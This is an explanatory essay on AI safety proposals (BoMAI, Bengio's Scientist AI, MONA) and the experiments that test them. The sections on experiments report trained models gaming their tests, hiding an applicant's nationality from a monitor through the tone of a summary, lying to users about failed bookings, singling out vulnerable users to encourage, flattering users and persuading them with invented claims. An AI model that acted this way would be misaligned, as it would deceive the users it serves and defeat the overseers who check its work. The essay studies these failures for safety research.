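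Cohen and Hutter also return to the simulated civilisations that Dai and Christiano raised as an objection to BoMAI. In Christiano's version, the civilisations broadcast data from randomly chosen worlds that they might be able to exploit, in case a predictor is relying on their broadcasts. Cohen and Hutter answer that the predictor could explain the same data more simply as coming directly from one of those worlds, so it should prefer that explanation.

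If Cohen and Hutter are right, an imitator probably won't cause human extinction, but it may still treat its readers badly. People flatter, lie and pursue goals in the outside world, and a good imitator will do the same, although it gains nothing by it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system trained on human text may take on the character of someone who would deceive others to preserve himself. They add that it could surpass any individual, because it learns from almost everyone's writing, works fast and can run as many cooperating copies. This weakens the reassurance that an imitator does only what a human would, since there is no record of what a person does when he can make a million copies of himself.

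### Scientist AI

In the same paper, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that explains what people write without imitating them. It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could account for the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the plausible theories.

From the sentence "this herb cures migraine", the system should learn only that somebody wrote it. Whether the herb works is a hidden fact that may help to explain why. Suppose that one herb in ten works, and that enthusiastic reviews appear for 90% of the herbs that work and 60% of those that don't, because sellers write reviews too. For a herb with such reviews, the probability that it works is

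(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

An imitator that continued the reviews would go on praising the herb.

According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI poses the danger they fear only if it combines intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only output probabilities, and its training should give it no goals. Developers would train it to fit a fixed set of data, and the effects of its answers would not change its training score, so flattering the reader would not improve that score. A system trained to be accurate over the long term would be more worrying, since it could raise its score by making the world more predictable.

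Given the data and the initial assumptions, each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible. Every answer to it is equally valid, so the system should reject it. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users can ask for a probability on the assumption that nobody will ever see the answer. The counterfactual oracle uses the same idea but requires some answers to actually be erased.

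A real system would be only approximately trained, and one of the many possible approximations might be dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to show that training is unlikely to produce one. They require it to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never select a predictor for what its answers cause. They may not even choose between saved versions by how well each performed in use. Their theorem then states that

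probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit to the training objective, counting all possible predictors before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share.

The argument that R is small assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor understates the danger in 30 separate answers, and a random predictor has a 0.1 probability of doing so in each. If the errors are independent, the share of random predictors that make all 30 is 10^−30. Even if training made such predictors a billion times more common, the probability of getting one would be at most 10^−21.

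These invented figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. If a single flaw in the network, such as a goal it had picked up by accident, caused all 30 errors together, the share could be far larger. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a hidden goal would have to produce a very particular pattern of errors, and that consequence-invariant training never rewards this pattern. That is a good reason to expect C to be modest, but the theorem takes the sizes of C and R as given, and the argument that they are small is much less rigorous than the theorem.

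The paper's argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, or honest mistakes due to poor data. The paper gives only a list of requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, not a finished algorithm, and it acknowledges that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express in sentences. A 2026 press release from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, describes an AI that "predicts the truth", but a predictor can be honest in the paper's sense and still be wrong.

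A Scientist AI could help people choose informative experiments, but it would leave them to run the laboratory or company. Someone could remove this limitation by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a certain goal and carrying out the answers. The combined system would then be an agent with goals about the outside world, even though the predictor inside it has none. Bengio's group therefore wants the predictor to act as a guardrail too, estimating the harm a proposed action might do and blocking the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses how to assure the safety of whole systems, endorses this role but treats the predictor as one of several layers, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

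### When accurate answers mislead or harm

Even an accurate answer can leave its reader with a false belief. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 6 was correct for a world in which nobody read it, but an investor who read it and expected the company to make 6 would be wrong. A patient who hears that an operation has a 90% chance of success may agree to it without learning what "success" will feel like. Scoring the accuracy of the 90% doesn't reward a system for explaining this, though none of these systems would gain by omitting it.

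Accuracy also can't determine which of two self-fulfilling forecasts to publish. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance of a bank failing would keep its depositors calm, while publishing a 95% chance would start a run. Either forecast would be accurate once published. In the 2026 design, separate code selects the forecast using explicit criteria. People write those criteria, so someone still decides what happens to the depositors, but others can inspect how the choice is made.

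Other answers do harm because they are accurate and the reader understands them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons or tailor propaganda to particular voters. The guardrail in the 2026 version would withhold an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, raised the logarithm of the odds of harm by more than a set amount. If releasing the answer raised the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the logarithm would rise by about 0.7, so a system with a limit of 0.5 would refuse. But a refusal can also reveal information. If someone asks about twenty possible poisons and the system refuses to answer about three, they learn which three to investigate.

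## What experiments with trained models show

No computer can run BoMAI, so nobody can watch how it treats the outside world or its operator. But researchers have trained other systems under some of the same conditions. Some researchers removed the rewards a system could earn later and checked whether the system still prepared for them. Others trained systems on people's approval and looked at how the systems won that approval.

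BoMAI maximises the current episode's reward by definition. Training only makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and a trained network may also pick up other habits or aims. These experiments can therefore show what a training method encourages, but not that the network has no other aims.

### Training without later rewards

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method with an even shorter horizon than BoMAI's. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's action at step i to increase the reward at that step plus all the rewards that follow. MONA counts only

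r_i = r_i^I + r_i^A

Here r_i^I is the immediate reward. The approval, r_i^A, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without observing what the action leads to. BoMAI's operator is in a similar position when she scores a research proposal before anyone has tried it. The main difference is that BoMAI plans for a whole episode, while a MONA agent plans for a single step.

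Farquhar and colleagues prove a result much like the informal argument for BoMAI, using the same kind of causal diagram. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, since the approval comes from her.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. Another language model scored these tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Gemini then wrote a program and earned up to 1 more point, depending on how many of its own tests the program passed.

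Suppose the problem is to tell whether a number is prime. The agent could test only primes, such as 2, 3 and 5, for which the right output is always "true". It would earn 1 for correct tests and 1 more for a program that passed them all by always returning "true", for a total of 2. If it wrote varied tests and an honest program that passed 70% of them, it would earn 1.7. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they lead to a higher reward at the second step. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 1 at the first step, and the second step's reward doesn't count towards the choice of tests, so training doesn't favour the easy ones.

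The researchers ran each method ten times with the same rewards. Agents with ordinary training earned more measured reward, but they wrote trivial tests, and their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The starting point was artificial, because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that training had room to improve it.

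A second experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA agent scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its score.

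Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's approval of the summary. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The agent still looked only one step ahead, but it went back to hiding the nationality in its summaries. This supports BoMAI's rule that the operator must finish scoring before the door opens, because a short horizon protects against planning for later events only if those events can't affect the score.

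### The price of a short horizon

In a third experiment, the researchers varied the agent's horizon in a simple grid world. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera monitored the hole, and the episode ended when it detected a box going in. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Agents that looked only one step ahead didn't learn to block the camera, but they needed good approval to do the task. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon an agent needed to get even one box into the hole.

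Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance wherever the best strategy is one that people can't foresee. Their example is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who made the same mistake would not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it. The researchers developed MONA for systems whose strategies people could no longer evaluate, and they don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes they consider limited enough for people to catch and correct.

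The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, far fewer than an agent would take when working for days. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could still write a program that recognised the expected tests and printed the answers. Flattery usually takes a single step too. MONA stops training from encouraging a model to plan ahead, but the model could still have acquired a longer-range aim elsewhere.

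### How long-range behaviour can return

Five years earlier, David Krueger, who had raised the objection about computing time in the discussion of BoMAI, had found that cutting the horizon to one step does not always make a learner myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave learners a game in which the payoff depended on the learner's own previous choice:

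| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always brings 0.5 more reward now and 1 less at the next step. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should still defect, because the loss comes later. In the experiments, simple myopic learners almost always defected.

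The researchers then added population-based training, a method developers use to tune learning programs. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that had cooperated earlier had better payoffs at selection, so the method copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner still optimized only its immediate reward.

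Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without selection, with its horizon also set to one step. Krueger and colleagues explain this as a mistake about cause and effect. A learner that tends to repeat its last action mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, so its estimate for cooperating can end up at least as high as its estimate for defecting.

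They had more success with a remedy that moved each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so that another learner received the benefit of its cooperation. This brought cooperation down to nearly the level of the simple learners, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news site, where population-based training made the site's predictions accurate sooner but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The researchers had built the possibility of such drift into the simulation, so the size of the drift is weak evidence about real news sites.

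BoMAI has no population of rivals, but its developers could create one by tinkering with the setup until it worked, as Cohen planned. If they tried several versions and kept the one with the highest average reward over many episodes, they would favour any version whose answers in one episode happened to make operators more generous in the next. This selection would reward influence beyond the episode even if every version were perfectly myopic. The developers would need a rule against such selection, like the one Bengio and his co-authors set for their predictor, but that rule would make it harder for them to learn from experience.

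An AI system whose aim is confined to the current task can also act on the outside world if it isn't isolated from it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

### Training on users' ratings

An agent in a sealed room or with a short horizon still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model under that incentive. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. They then trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

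In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to make the trip. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the model learned to encourage these users because they rated encouragement highly.

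Real users would not all reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users vulnerable. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and to encourage only them. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this pays. Suppose good advice earns 0.8 from everyone, while encouragement earns 1 from vulnerable users and 0.1 from the rest. Encouraging everyone would earn an average of

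0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118

Encouraging only the vulnerable users would earn 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.804, slightly more than giving everyone good advice. Training can still produce this behavior if the model can tell which users are vulnerable.

These conversations were only one or two exchanges long, so a short horizon did not prevent the manipulation. The theorem about MONA would lead one to expect this result. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

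The behaviour was hard to remove. Adding ordinary safety training data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Having another language model discard harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the ticket and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. BoMAI's monitor would have the same problem.

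Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the problem either. When 2% of the users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Its written reasoning was not a reliable warning, because the model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. An overseer who read the reasoning might have found it reassuring.

The users in this study were programs, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to give good ratings to bad advice, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would do so. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually than users are, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater. BoMAI's operator rates the answers, but like a user she also writes the questions and replies. These reveal a good deal about her, which could make her easier to exploit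 than a paid rater.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

Most developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They train a second program, the reward model, to predict how people will rate answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested on people whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

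In one task, a language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people, who could see the passage, then had three minutes each to decide whether an answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write their own tests for it. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

RLHF increased the share of answers that people accepted by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programming task. The share of correct answers hardly changed. People also became worse at spotting errors:

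| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model invented more believable statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few simple tests people tended to write.

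Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code for the reading task cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passages at all. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could only become more convincing.

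They repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passages and made other changes, including using a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned very little. The original model had become less accurate as its score rose, but the newer one did not. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human-judge part of the study. They also accept that approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems optimised for users' feedback.

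Their criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, because developers would normally try to give a model the information it needs. But people did accept the wrong answers, which shows what approval can teach a system when it can't work out the correct answers or the scorer can't recognise them. BoMAI would be in a similar position on the hardest questions, such as how to plan for pensions thirty years from now. For questions that it can answer and the operator can check, the better guide is the corrected experiment, in which the rewards made the model more accurate.

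### What flattery does to the user

People may also reward a system for taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people consulted an AI about a conflict with someone else. Those who used a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than those who used one that did not flatter them. They also rated the model's responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

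One possible reason is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The study measured what people were willing to do, which may differ from what they later did.

If BoMAI's operator described a quarrel with her brother, the agent would have a reason to take her side, and no one could tell from the high score she gave it that anything was wrong. Damage to the relationship would be a side effect, so the agent could cause it and still be benign.

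### How persuasive current systems are

Dai and Cohen had no measurements when they argued about whether BoMAI could make its operator devoted to it. Some now exist for text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, using leading models from several companies.

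In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of persuader they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings relative to that comparison group, and how much further the AI moved them, in percentage points:

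| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

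The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

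This gives some support to Dai's proposal to limit the length of BoMAI's answers. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, so the limit reduced its influence without making it harmless. People also couldn't protect themselves by noticing falsehoods, because whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). False claims could also mislead an operator who scored answers by how much she felt she had learned, because they were as strongly associated with that feeling as true ones.

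The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the comparison group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the influence then faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the people who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

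### Persuasion and control

These effects are large for a single conversation, but an average shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale and an extra 21 pence given away from a small bonus are far from the total control that some thought experiments about BoMAI assume. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys, talking to strangers about matters where little was at stake. An operator who knows that the agent is trying to get a high score from her might be more careful. However, Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier work in which labelling messages as written by AI did not make them less persuasive.

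In another respect, the measurements may understate what BoMAI could do. The researchers instructed existing models to persuade by giving information. BoMAI would choose from everything it could write based on the effect on one particular reader, and its model of her would improve with every episode. No experiment has tested a system like that, so the results can't confirm or refute Dai's estimate that something like hypnosis would be the agent's best strategy.

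BoMAI would not need total control over the operator to have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose honest answers earn 0.6 each and persuasive padding raises the operator's score by 0.13. This number matches the size of the measured effect, but is only an illustration, since changing someone's view of a policy isn't the same as raising a score. Over 20 timesteps, the agent would gain 20 × 0.13 = 2.6, and it would take that gain even if the operator remained sceptical about everything else.

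BoMAI collects its reward before the door opens, so it gains nothing extra from influence that lasts beyond the episode. Whether the effect fades matters considerably more to the outside world, because Dai's worst case requires an operator who still holds the agent's ideas when she goes home and spreads them to others. The follow-up makes that look less likely after a single conversation. But an operator may return for many episodes, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. BoMAI could cause such a build-up without planning it, by using whatever works on her each time she returns.
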